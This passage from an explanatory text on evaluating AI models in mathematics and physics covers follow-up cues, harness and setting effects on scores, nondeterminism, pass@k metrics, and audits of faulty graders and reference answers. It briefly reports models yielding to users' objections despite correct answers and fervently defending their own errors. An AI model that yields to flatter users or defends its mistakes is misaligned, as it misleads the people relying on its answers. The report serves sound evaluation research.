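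Those judgements come from a few people asking different questions. The mathematicians who tried Grok 4 praised its references, for example, but Epoch AI calls the contrast with Deep Think anecdotal because nobody gave both models the same requests. The descriptions also go out of date quickly. AI systems have since solved most of First Proof's research problems, so weak proofs in 2025 don't show what the best current models can do.

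### A controlled study of conversations

Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled test of this kind in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*. They asked volunteers, from undergraduates to professors, to prove university-level theorems with help from three OpenAI models, without knowing which model they were using. The volunteers could exchange up to 20 messages on a problem, and afterwards they rated each reply from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness. The study collected 261 rated exchanges.

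Ratings for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83, but they sometimes differed. One volunteer rated an error-filled reply 2 for correctness but 4 for helpfulness because it contained the outline of a correct proof. Volunteers tended to begin a conversation by pasting in the problem or asking for a definition, and later questioned particular steps or tried to correct them. The models were good at definitions but poor at using corrections. A model often apologised and repeated the mistake until the volunteer gave up.

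Three experts also questioned GPT-4 more freely. Wenda Li asked it to prove Chebyshev's inequality, which, for any positive k, limits how often a random quantity falls more than k standard deviations from its average. He then asked if the proof still worked for particular values of k, including √2 − 1 and √2 − 2. GPT-4 answered correctly, recognising that the proof does not apply to √2 − 2 because it is negative. A memorised proof would not be enough to answer the follow-up, so this is good evidence that GPT-4 could apply the condition that k must be positive.

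The reliability of an assessment depends on how well the person making it can judge the model's replies. Some volunteers who doubted they could solve a problem themselves gave wrong replies full marks for correctness. Collins and colleagues suggest having outside experts assess the conversations as well.

### Hints, pushback and stopping

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if he could not see anyone who knew the answer. The horse was responding to tiny movements that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number.

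A questioner's follow-up questions can reveal to a chat model whether its answer was right. Suppose an evaluator asks "are you sure?" only after wrong answers. A model guessing at random among four options will be right on its first guess 25% of the time. If it switches to an option it hasn't tried after each "are you sure?", it will reach the right answer within three guesses 75% of the time. The evaluator may then report that the model solved the problem with a little prompting.

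Cues can also lead a model towards a wrong answer. When Arkoudas told GPT-4 to find an example of something impossible, the request implied that an example existed. This can't fully explain its failure, because GPT-4 also answered wrongly when he later asked neutrally whether one existed. A failure is stronger evidence of a weakness when the model has been given helpful hints. William Hart, another expert in the study by Collins and colleagues, asked GPT-4 to prove that an infinite nest of square roots equals 3. He suggested removing the roots one at a time to look for a pattern. GPT-4 followed the suggestion but made serious algebra errors at every attempt.

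Models may also yield to an objection because they tend to agree with the user. In one of the expert sessions, GPT-4 began to apologise when the questioner asked how certain it was, although its answer was correct. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports the opposite fault in a newer model, GPT-5, which can make mistakes and then "ardently defend them". Holding firm is therefore not enough to show that a model understands, so an evaluator should object wrongly to some correct answers and rightly to some incorrect ones. To do well on both, a model has to judge the objections rather than always yield or always hold firm.

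The evaluator also decides when to stop. Volunteers in the study by Collins and colleagues tended to stop when a reply was clearly good or clearly hopeless. One gave each model three questions at first, to be fair, but later stopped whenever the conversation no longer seemed productive. This makes the length of the test depend on the result, though it is sensible for someone who wants help with a proof. Choosing among several attempts causes a similar problem. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions*, its answers to an earlier set of First Proof problems, that some are the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". Readers who check those proofs still can't tell how often the model would have produced one without human selection.

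### Setting the rules in advance

Evaluators can prevent much of this by writing the follow-up questions before the session. For the frog puzzle, they might plan to ask for an explanation, change the nightly slip and request a counterexample, whatever the model answers first. Right and wrong answers then get the same follow-ups, so the follow-ups don't reveal whether the first answer was right. Objections are harder to script because whether an objection is right depends on the answer, so evaluators have to prepare one for each likely answer.

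Using a script also loses some of the advantage of having a person there, because an evaluator who notices an unexpected error can't pursue it. One solution is to finish the scripted questions first and score only those, then explore freely and report anything interesting separately.

The stopping rule should be just as definite. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (chorrocks, 2026) asked many models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, a trick question because the car has to be there. Each run used a new conversation with no follow-ups, and only the first reply counted. Of 51 runs, 11 passed, 21 failed, and the rest fell into two categories in between. Four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word when their reasoning mode was off, so the blogger did not count this as four independent failures of reasoning. A test with follow-ups can instead set a fixed number of messages and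 report the score after the first reply separately from the final score.

Published transcripts let readers look for hints the evaluator gave without noticing. Davis and Aaronson published all their problems and the lightly edited output of both systems, and Collins and colleagues released their conversations along with the ratings. But readers can't tell from the transcripts whether the evaluator left out other sessions. Others can send the published messages to a newer model, but if it answers the first one differently, the next message may no longer make sense.

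## Model settings and whether a result can be repeated

Two teams can run the same benchmark on the same model, with the same questions and scoring rule, and get scores that differ by a factor of three, because a score also depends on how each team set up the model.

### What to record

Anyone who wants to rerun a test needs the details in this table. The measured effects come from Epoch AI, which reviewed how evaluators run benchmarks and repeated some of the tests.

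| Detail to record | How it can move the score |
|---|---|
| Model version and date | A company can change the model behind a product name without changing the name. |
| Instructions and temperature | On GPQA-Diamond, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss averaged from 74% to 80% across several combinations. Repeat runs with unchanged settings varied about as much. |
| Reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works before it answers | One hosting service never received this setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. |
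| Tools | A model with web search may find the benchmark's answers online. |
| Harness, the software around the model | On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, a change of harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. |
| Programming interface | The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers, between its own interface and a standard one. |
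| Token and time limits | The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, and some hosts allow fewer. |
| Number of attempts, and the rule for failed requests | A program may count a request that never reached the model as a wrong answer. |

These settings matter less on simple tests. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for eight leading models, each from a different developer, with scores from its own runs. The largest difference was 2.8 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In GPQA-Diamond, the model answers one multiple-choice question at a time, so the harness has far less influence than in a test where the model must take hundreds of actions.

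A chat window normally shows a product name and perhaps a choice of reasoning effort, but not the exact version, the company's standing instructions to the model or the token limit. It may also give the model notes from the user's earlier conversations. Someone who had asked Grok 4 the flagstone question only in the web app could not have found out why it did worse there. People who test a model by hand can avoid most of these problems by using the programming interface, where they choose many of the settings themselves.

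### o3-mini on FrontierMath

In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt. Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, measured 11% for the same model at the same effort. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computation or tested on a different selection of the problems, but it did not know enough about OpenAI's methods to say which.

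Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had the reasoning traces from the high-scoring run. In a reply to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a blog post about the discrepancy, he described the traces as extremely long, with the extra length used for objections to earlier steps, corrections and backtracking. He was fairly sure that the public could not get that level of performance from o3-mini. Both scores may therefore be accurate, but they come from two different systems with the same name.

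The post's author, a former silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had tested o3-mini by hand and found it much weaker than its 32% score on FrontierMath seemed to imply. Most of the test problems came from KöMaL, a Hungarian contest that gives school pupils a month to write proofs. The model solved about 40% of the contest's 5-point problems and very few of its 6-point ones. One 5-point problem is to decide whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once while making a jump of every possible length exactly once. Five pupils aged about 14 or 15 had solved it, but o3-mini got even the yes-or-no answer wrong on every try.

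These tests do not contradict OpenAI's score, because they differed from its run in two ways. The author used the ordinary chat window, with at most a few tries per problem, and asked for proofs, while FrontierMath problems require an answer that a program can check. The author thought the type of problem mattered more, because hard problems with short answers often need careful calculation more than original ideas. OpenAI's figures partly support this, since o3-mini did almost as well on the benchmark's hardest level (28%) as on the whole set. But in Epoch AI's runs, the model at medium effort did much better on the easiest level than on the other two.

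After Glazer's reply, the author accepted that longer reasoning had helped the model more than expected. The obvious test of the two explanations would be to run OpenAI's high-scoring setup on the KöMaL problems, but no outsider could do that.

### ARC-AGI-3 with and without memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules by acting, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, built a plain harness so that every company's model would play under the same conditions.

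OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness discarded the private reasoning of the model GPT-5.6 Sol after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old messages before they are lost. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

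OpenAI has an interest in a higher score. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves company-specific settings out of its official results to keep comparisons fair. It later tested OpenAI's next major model with and without such settings, and the results confirm that the setup greatly affects the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public.

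| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort greatly affects the model's score in the standard harness, but more effort doesn't always help, and the model did better with none than with a little. In the adapted harness, reasoning effort hardly affects the score. An experimenter who used only one harness would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. The better scores also cost less, with the 99.9% run at about $19,000 and the 62.7% run at $26,000.

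In November 2026 the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It was the first model to reach 100%, and headlines such as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that score without mentioning the setup.

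According to ARC Prize, the standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface. The adapted harness measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer would get. But a score of 100% for one company's model in its own harness isn't comparable to another company's standard score. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels each one.

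### Failed requests

MathArena's organisers, Dekoninck and colleagues, found that instructions, tool limits and failures in the programming interface can substantially change a score. They call it "underelicitation" when a faulty setup hides what a model can do. When possible, they first try to reproduce the developer's own result, and if the numbers differ, they look for the reason before publishing.

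Failed requests can lower a model's score if the program marks them as wrong answers. For example, a model that would answer 80% of the questions correctly scores only 72% if 10% of its requests fail at random. MathArena repeats failed requests until they succeed, but its team found that many retries can raise or lower a score. One possible reason is that long replies fail more often, so retrying favours questions and attempts with shorter replies. If failures are too frequent, the team leaves the model out until the service becomes more stable.

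Since August 2026, MathArena has run each model in the programming tool its developer recommends, such as Codex for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code for Claude Fable 5.1. In the team's comparisons, the choice of tool had little effect on overall performance, unlike on ARC-AGI-3. This is probably because a mathematics question is given in full at the start, so the model doesn't need to remember what it learned over hundreds of earlier moves.

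### Why identical requests get different replies

Even with every setting recorded and the temperature at zero, the same request can produce a different reply. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

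A commercial server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. This can change the results slightly, which matters when two possible next tokens are almost tied. Once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. For its essay on nondeterminism, Thinking Machines sent one open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company rewrote the relevant calculations so that group size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

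Only someone who controls the server can make that fix, so for most testers a repeatable result means a similar score over many questions or attempts, not identical text. Different wording often doesn't matter, as with the two versions of Feynman's birthplace, which are both correct. But a long reasoning trace has thousands of places where it can branch, and some branches end in a different answer.

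### Models that change or disappear

A rerun also requires the original model. Companies often sell a model under a general name that later points to a newer version, so tests run in March and June may involve different models. Using a dated version avoids this until the company withdraws it. After that, outsiders can only study saved replies.

Open models solve the problem of withdrawal because anyone can download and keep their files. But most people rent access to them from hosting companies, and Epoch AI found that the choice of host changed the GPQA-Diamond scores of every open model it tried. Some hosts cut replies short, returned empty ones or rejected requests because of heavy traffic. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted errors that remained after three retries as wrong answers. It doesn't do this in its normal benchmark runs, so the scores exaggerate the effect on a careful evaluation.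 Hosting problems affected new models more than established ones, and people most want results in the first weeks after a release.

The questions in a benchmark can also change from one run to another. OpenAI once reported results on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because it had trouble running the other 23. Someone who reruns all 500 is giving a slightly different test, so the record has to include the version of the question set and any questions the tester left out.

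### Scores from several attempts

Since replies vary, many evaluators ask each question several times, and they can combine the attempts in different ways. Suppose a test has N questions, the model makes k attempts at each, and cᵢ of its attempts at question i are correct.

- **mean@k** is the average accuracy over all attempts: (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / k).
- **pass@k** is the share of questions that the model solves at least once: (number of questions with cᵢ ≥ 1) / N.
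- **All-k success**, often written pass^k, is the share that it solves every time: (number of questions with cᵢ = k) / N.

If a model has the same chance p of solving every question and its attempts are independent, its expected single-attempt accuracy is p, its expected pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its expected all-k success is p^k. With p = 90% and k = 4, the same model is expected to score 99.99% on pass@4 (1 − 0.1⁴) but only 65.6% on all-4 success (0.9⁴).

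Real attempts are rarely independent in this way, because some questions are harder than others. A model might instead always solve nine questions in ten and never solve the tenth.

| Model | mean@4 | pass@4 | All-4 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance on every question | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| Always solves 90% of the questions, never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An ordinary benchmark score does not distinguish between them. Someone who can check answers easily might prefer the first model, since a second or third try nearly always works. The second is better for unattended work if the user can find out beforehand which questions it fails.

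An evaluator who has collected more than k attempts can use all of them by considering every set of k. If a model gets five out of six attempts right, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of those contain only correct answers. The estimate of all-4 success on that question is 5/15, or 33%. Pass@4 is 100%, because every set of four includes at least one correct answer.

Some developers score the most common answer from several attempts, a method called majority voting. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right each time, at least three of five independent attempts will be right about 68% of the time. A reader who sees only "68% accuracy" could easily mistake it for the rate on a single attempt. For o3-mini, OpenAI reported FrontierMath scores of 20% within eight tries and 32% on the first try with a Python tool, which are different measures from different setups.

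### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that measures how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

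The exam's strictest measure, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers out of 16. Family pass@4 measures whether a model can solve the family at least once. The team calls the difference between the two the Family Reliability Gap. The gap includes variation between related questions as well as between attempts at the same question, so it doesn't measure only chance in the model's replies.

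Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. These are the results for the top five.

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

Across all 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best family pass^4 score, 92.4%, and answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt. If its errors had been independent across questions and attempts, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Its score was much higher than that, which means its errors cluster in a small number of families, as with the second model in the table above. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of all wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped much less with these than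 with text and symbols.

The scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because the designers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers found such a failure absurd. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, but a fair comparison with family pass^4 would require people to answer all four questions in a family four times each.

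Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 432 of the exam's 544 questions are private, so outsiders can rerun only part of it and have to rely on Google DeepMind's leaderboard for the full result.

### Repeating human judgements

When people grade the answers, results can differ between repeats because of the graders as well as the model, so it helps to know which part of the evaluation somebody repeated.

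| Kind of repeat | What stays the same | What a different result may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model again | Questions, settings and marking scheme | Chance in the replies, or a change in the model or its settings |
| Grade the saved replies again | The replies | Inconsistent graders or an unclear marking scheme |
| Repeat the whole study | The published procedure | Any of these, or an important step that the procedure leaves out |

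The second round of marking by Mao and colleagues tested only the grading. Researchers can do this kind of check even after a company has withdrawn a model, as long as somebody kept the replies. Repeating a whole study is hardest, because new graders have to work out from the written description what the original graders did.

The best evidence on how often hand-run evaluations can be repeated comes from research on language software, where people commonly rate texts for qualities such as fluency or accuracy. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) reviewed human evaluations from five years of papers. They estimated that other researchers could repeat only about 5% of the evaluations from public information, and about 20% with help from the original researchers. The rest lacked essential details or were impractical to repeat.

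The ReproHum project planned to have laboratories repeat a selection of these studies. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz and colleagues reported that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to repeat and had enough obtainable information. They then found flaws in all but one of the experiments they had selected. So they decided to standardise each experiment rather than copy the original, and have two laboratories run the new version so that the two repeats could at least be compared with each other. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reported flaws in every selected experiment. In some, the researchers had loaded the wrong system's texts for people to judge, excluded participants without a rule set in advance, or published numbers that did not match their data.

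Where researchers had managed to repeat a study, the 2023 review found low agreement in both the scores and the conclusions. A repeat can agree with the original on one but not the other. Suppose graders first give two systems 4.0 and 3.6 out of 5. If a repeat gives them 3.4 and 3.0, the scores are quite different but the first system still wins. Scores of 3.7 and 3.8 would be closer to the originals but would reverse the result.

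Graders who mark proofs with a detailed rubric have a more definite task than people who rate the fluency of a text, so these percentages may be too pessimistic for mathematics. But a rubric would not prevent most of the flaws that ReproHum found. For example, if a researcher loads the wrong model's proofs, even a careful expert will mark the wrong proofs. Others can discover the mistake only if the researcher has kept the exact texts each grader saw.

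## Scoring final answers by machine

To score a reply, a program has to find the final answer in it, put that answer into a standard form and compare it with the reference answer. Each step can go wrong. When physicists checked answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks, they attributed only about one in sixteen to mistakes by the model.

### Finding and tidying the answer

The program finds the answer most easily when the model puts it in an agreed place, such as the "ANSWER" line in the Inspect tutorial. A model that doesn't follow the format can lose credit for a correct answer, which is why Epoch AI's evaluators had to recover nine of Deep Think's FrontierMath answers by hand. A program that searches the whole reply avoids this problem but may pick out the wrong text. For example, a program that takes the first option letter after the word "answer" would record A for the reply "The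 answer can't be A, because the block is moving, so it must be C."

Next the program removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as spaces, dollar signs or the comma in 10,000. This is called normalisation, and any of its rules can also remove a difference that matters. A rule that deletes commas turns "2,5", the German way to write two and a half, into 25. A rule that deletes units makes 5 metres equal to 5 kilometres.

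### Comparing it with the reference

There are five common ways to compare the two answers. The examples in this table are invented, except for "five" and "5", which comes from Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*

| Comparison | A correct answer it may reject | A wrong answer it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter | The right value, without its letter | None, though a guess may pick the right letter |
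| Text | "five", if the reference is "5" | "15, not 12", if the program only looks for "12" somewhere in the reply |
| Computer algebra, which subtracts one formula from the other and checks if the result simplifies to zero | A formula in notation the program can't read | x for √(x²), if the program assumes x is positive and the question doesn't |
| Expression edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one formula into the other | An equivalent formula in a different form | A formula with one wrong sign, which may earn partial credit |
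| Language model, which reads both answers and decides if they match | The right force, with the opposite sign convention | 3.1 for 3.14, if the grader is too relaxed about precision |

Scoring by edit distance can give a correct answer no credit, as happened with one problem in PHYBench, a set of 500 physics problems. Three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball, of weight P, rests on top. The task is to find the tension in the rope. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives √6P/(3 × 6), which is the reference answer. PHYBench's program gave the model's answer zero out of 100.

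An edit distance counts the parts that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one formula's tree of operations into the other's. It works as a test of correctness only if the program has first reduced both formulas to the same form. Evaluating both formulas numerically is a simple extra check that would have caught this error. Both give 0.1361 when P is 1, and two formulas that agree for several random values of their variables are almost certainly equal.

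A program has more chances to make a mistake when it scores an answer with several parts. A problem in another benchmark, PRISM-Physics, requires the speed, equation of motion and depth of a diver who has entered the water. The program gave GPT-5.6 Sol's answer zero, although all four parts matched the reference apart from details such as writing the acceleration as dV/dt instead of d²x/dt².

Language models are much better at recognising the same answer in different notation. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, uses one as its grader. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* prints the grader's instructions (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026). The grader receives the question, the reply and the reference answer. It copies out the reply's final answer, explains whether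 this differs meaningfully from the reference, and then answers yes or no. It may allow a small margin of error in numerical problems, but it must not try to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. That rule stops the grader from replacing the reference answer with its own, but if the reference is wrong, the grader will mark correct answers wrong.

The grader must also answer "no" if it finds any inconsistency or ambiguity, which can make it too strict. One HLE question asks for the force between the ends of a polymer, a long chain molecule, when they are close together. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a general formula, then a simpler form for short distances. The grader rejected the answer, although the simpler form matched the reference except for a minus sign, which the model had used to show that the force pulls the ends together. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's results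 page, warns that the choice of grading model and instructions can slightly change results on edge cases such as acceptable precision, and asks evaluators to publish both.

### What grading errors do to a score

Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, the grader rejects a share r of its correct answers, and it accepts a share f of its wrong ones. Then:

observed score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

The first term is the share of answers that are correct and accepted by the grader, and the second is the share that are wrong but accepted. If a = 0.90, r = 0.40 and f = 0.02, the score is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.542. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly therefore scores 54.2%. Even a perfect model would score only 60% with this grader, so a reader could easily conclude that the questions are still very hard for AI.

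False acceptances matter more for weak models. With the same grader, a model that gets 10% of the questions right scores 7.8%, and nearly a quarter of that score comes from wrong answers the grader accepted.

The false-rejection rate can also differ between models, because one may happen to write formulas in the same form as the benchmark's answer key. If a second model is also right 90% of the time but the grader rejects only 5% of its correct answers, it scores 85.7%. The two models are right equally often, but their scores differ by more than 31 points.

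A faulty reference answer has the same effects as a faulty grader, because correct answers are rejected and any answer that repeats the mistake is accepted. If a question has no definite answer, correctness isn't defined for it, and the only remedies are to repair or remove the question.

### An audit of six physics benchmarks

In September 2026, a team led from Yale published a large check of this kind, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Frontier models had scored low on several physics benchmarks, but physicists who used them in their work reported that they were very capable. To find the reason for this discrepancy, the team had physicists examine the questions, the reference answers and the models' replies.

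Three of the six benchmarks, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, consist largely of exercise and exam problems. The others are HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam; CMT-Benchmark, on the theory of condensed matter such as solids and liquids; and CritPt, a set of unpublished research-level problems that, according to Epoch AI, more than 50 physicists created. The audit covered only text questions with a definite final answer. Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed problems in their own subfields and sorted the apparent errors into three classes.

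- **Benchmark error:** the question or its reference answer is faulty.
- **Grader error:** both are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejected it.
- **Model error:** both are sound and the model's answer is wrong.

Each case got one label, and a faulty question counted as a benchmark error whatever the model had answered.

Some of the faults are obvious on inspection. The reference answer to an HLE question about the apparent angles between stars gives the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) as −√2. This ratio can't be negative, because a cosine is never more than 1. The question's author derived the right expression but then made an arithmetic mistake. The correct value is 2 − √2, which is the answer GPT-5.6 Sol gave.

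Other faults take a specialist to notice. One CritPt problem is to find the lowest energy of a magnetic model in which every coupling has strength 1. Physicists write this model with either of two sets of operators, and the operators in one set are half the size of those in the other. The energy depends on products of two operators, so the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. The question didn't specify which convention to use, so the expert repaired it by adding the formula.

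These are the 308 cases.

| Benchmark | Cases | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | unknown | 21 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| All six | 308 | 19 | 95 | 194 |

Benchmark errors make up 63% of the cases, grader errors 31% and model errors 6%. Ansari and colleagues couldn't count grader errors for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark because they had no original verdicts on individual questions. Of the 95 grader errors they found, 88 came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both use rule-based programs.

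The team then removed or repaired the faulty questions and retested the models, with a language model as the grader. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the three benchmarks that specialists wrote. All scores are mean@4 except the first CritPt score, which is a mean@5 from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks and publishes rankings.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
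|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The corrections also changed how the models compared on PHYBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. After the corrections, all three scored between 87% and 91%, with GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead. The original 20-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore came mostly from differences in how often the program accepted their answers.

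Removing the faulty cases makes the model's real mistakes easier to study. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still got right at most once in four attempts. On one, it correctly worked out the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but on every attempt it added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. On another, it used a rule about the centre of mass of an exploding projectile's fragments that applies only at a single instant, although the fragments could land at different times.

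### Testing the corrected scores

The audit shows that the original scores were much too low. The corrected scores are less certain, for different reasons on different benchmarks.

On HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, the auditors examined only questions on which the original grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts (up to five per question on the first two benchmarks, one on the others). This saved a great deal of expert time, but it meant they did not check the 252 questions on which the grader had accepted an answer. If 5% of those answers were wrong, the model would have made about 13 more errors, roughly doubling the 12 that the auditors found among the 250 questions they examined. The audit therefore gives good evidence about false rejections on these four benchmarks but none about false acceptances.

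The auditors also dropped the faulty questions from these four benchmarks, which raises the scores automatically. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol originally scored 47.3% on 202 questions, equivalent to 95.5 correct answers. If all of those were on the 116 questions that remained, its original score on the smaller set would have been 82%, higher than the corrected 78.7%. Removing questions the model had failed can therefore account for the whole improvement, with no change in the grading.

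The removal was fair only if the questions really were faulty. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved a question correctly and was marked wrong only because the reference answer was wrong, so they weren't simply removing its failures. The star problem is a clear example. But two people who independently reviewed 84 of the 98 rejected HLE-Physics questions chose different labels for 24 of them, and a third review settled each disagreement. In 13 of the 24, one reviewer had blamed the benchmark and the other the model. If all 13 had gone back into the test and the model had failed every one, its score would have been about 71%, still far above 47%.

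This check doesn't cover mistakes that both reviewers made. Reviewers on these four benchmarks also saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which could have led both to the same wrong conclusion.

Using one model's failures to choose which questions to examine also affects comparisons between models. A faulty question stayed in the test if GPT-5.6 Sol happened to get it "right", even if Claude Fable 5 was marked wrong on it. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points before the audit and by 3 points after it. Some of the larger gap may come from this way of choosing questions.

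CMT-Benchmark provides stronger evidence. The experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not a model had failed them. They repaired 29 and dropped only one. The team used the same grader before and after, so the 26-point rise comes almost entirely from the repairs. Ansari and colleagues say the repairs correct mistakes or state necessary assumptions without simplifying the physics. Stating an assumption can still make a problem easier if part of the difficulty was noticing that it was needed. Only one expert reviewed each question, so the review doesn't show how often a second expert would have made the same repair.

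CritPt has the largest rise, and it is the hardest to check because its official reference answers are secret. The auditors worked out their own reference answers for the 56 of its 70 problems that they had the expertise to cover. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before the auditors repaired any questions. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the difference from the official 32.3% comes from how the two teams evaluated the answers, not from badly written questions.

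The choice of problems can't explain the difference. Even if the model had failed all 14 missing problems in the official test, it would have scored only about 40% on the other 56. The remaining 42 points must come mainly from the reference answers, the grading or the way the two teams ran the model. The auditors could use AI tools to work out their reference answers, as long as they verified the results themselves, so some of those answers may share the models' mistakes. Outsiders can't determine the cause without seeing the official answers.

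A separate set of corrections supports the audit. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an internal version of CritPt in which experts had corrected 31 problem statements. Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% on it over 16 attempts. Anthropic benefits from a high score, and it used a different model, grader and set of corrections, so it doesn't mean much that 88.4% is close to 87.5%. But two teams had experts review the problems, and both got scores far above the official ones.

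High scores on these benchmarks don't show that a model can do physics research. Ansari and colleagues also gave several open problems in theoretical physics to teams of GPT-based agents, and the agents didn't fully solve any of them.

### Four audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Earlier checks of the full benchmark had also found faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using an AI program that searches scientific papers and some independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the benchmark's original reviewers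 had spent only a few minutes on each question.

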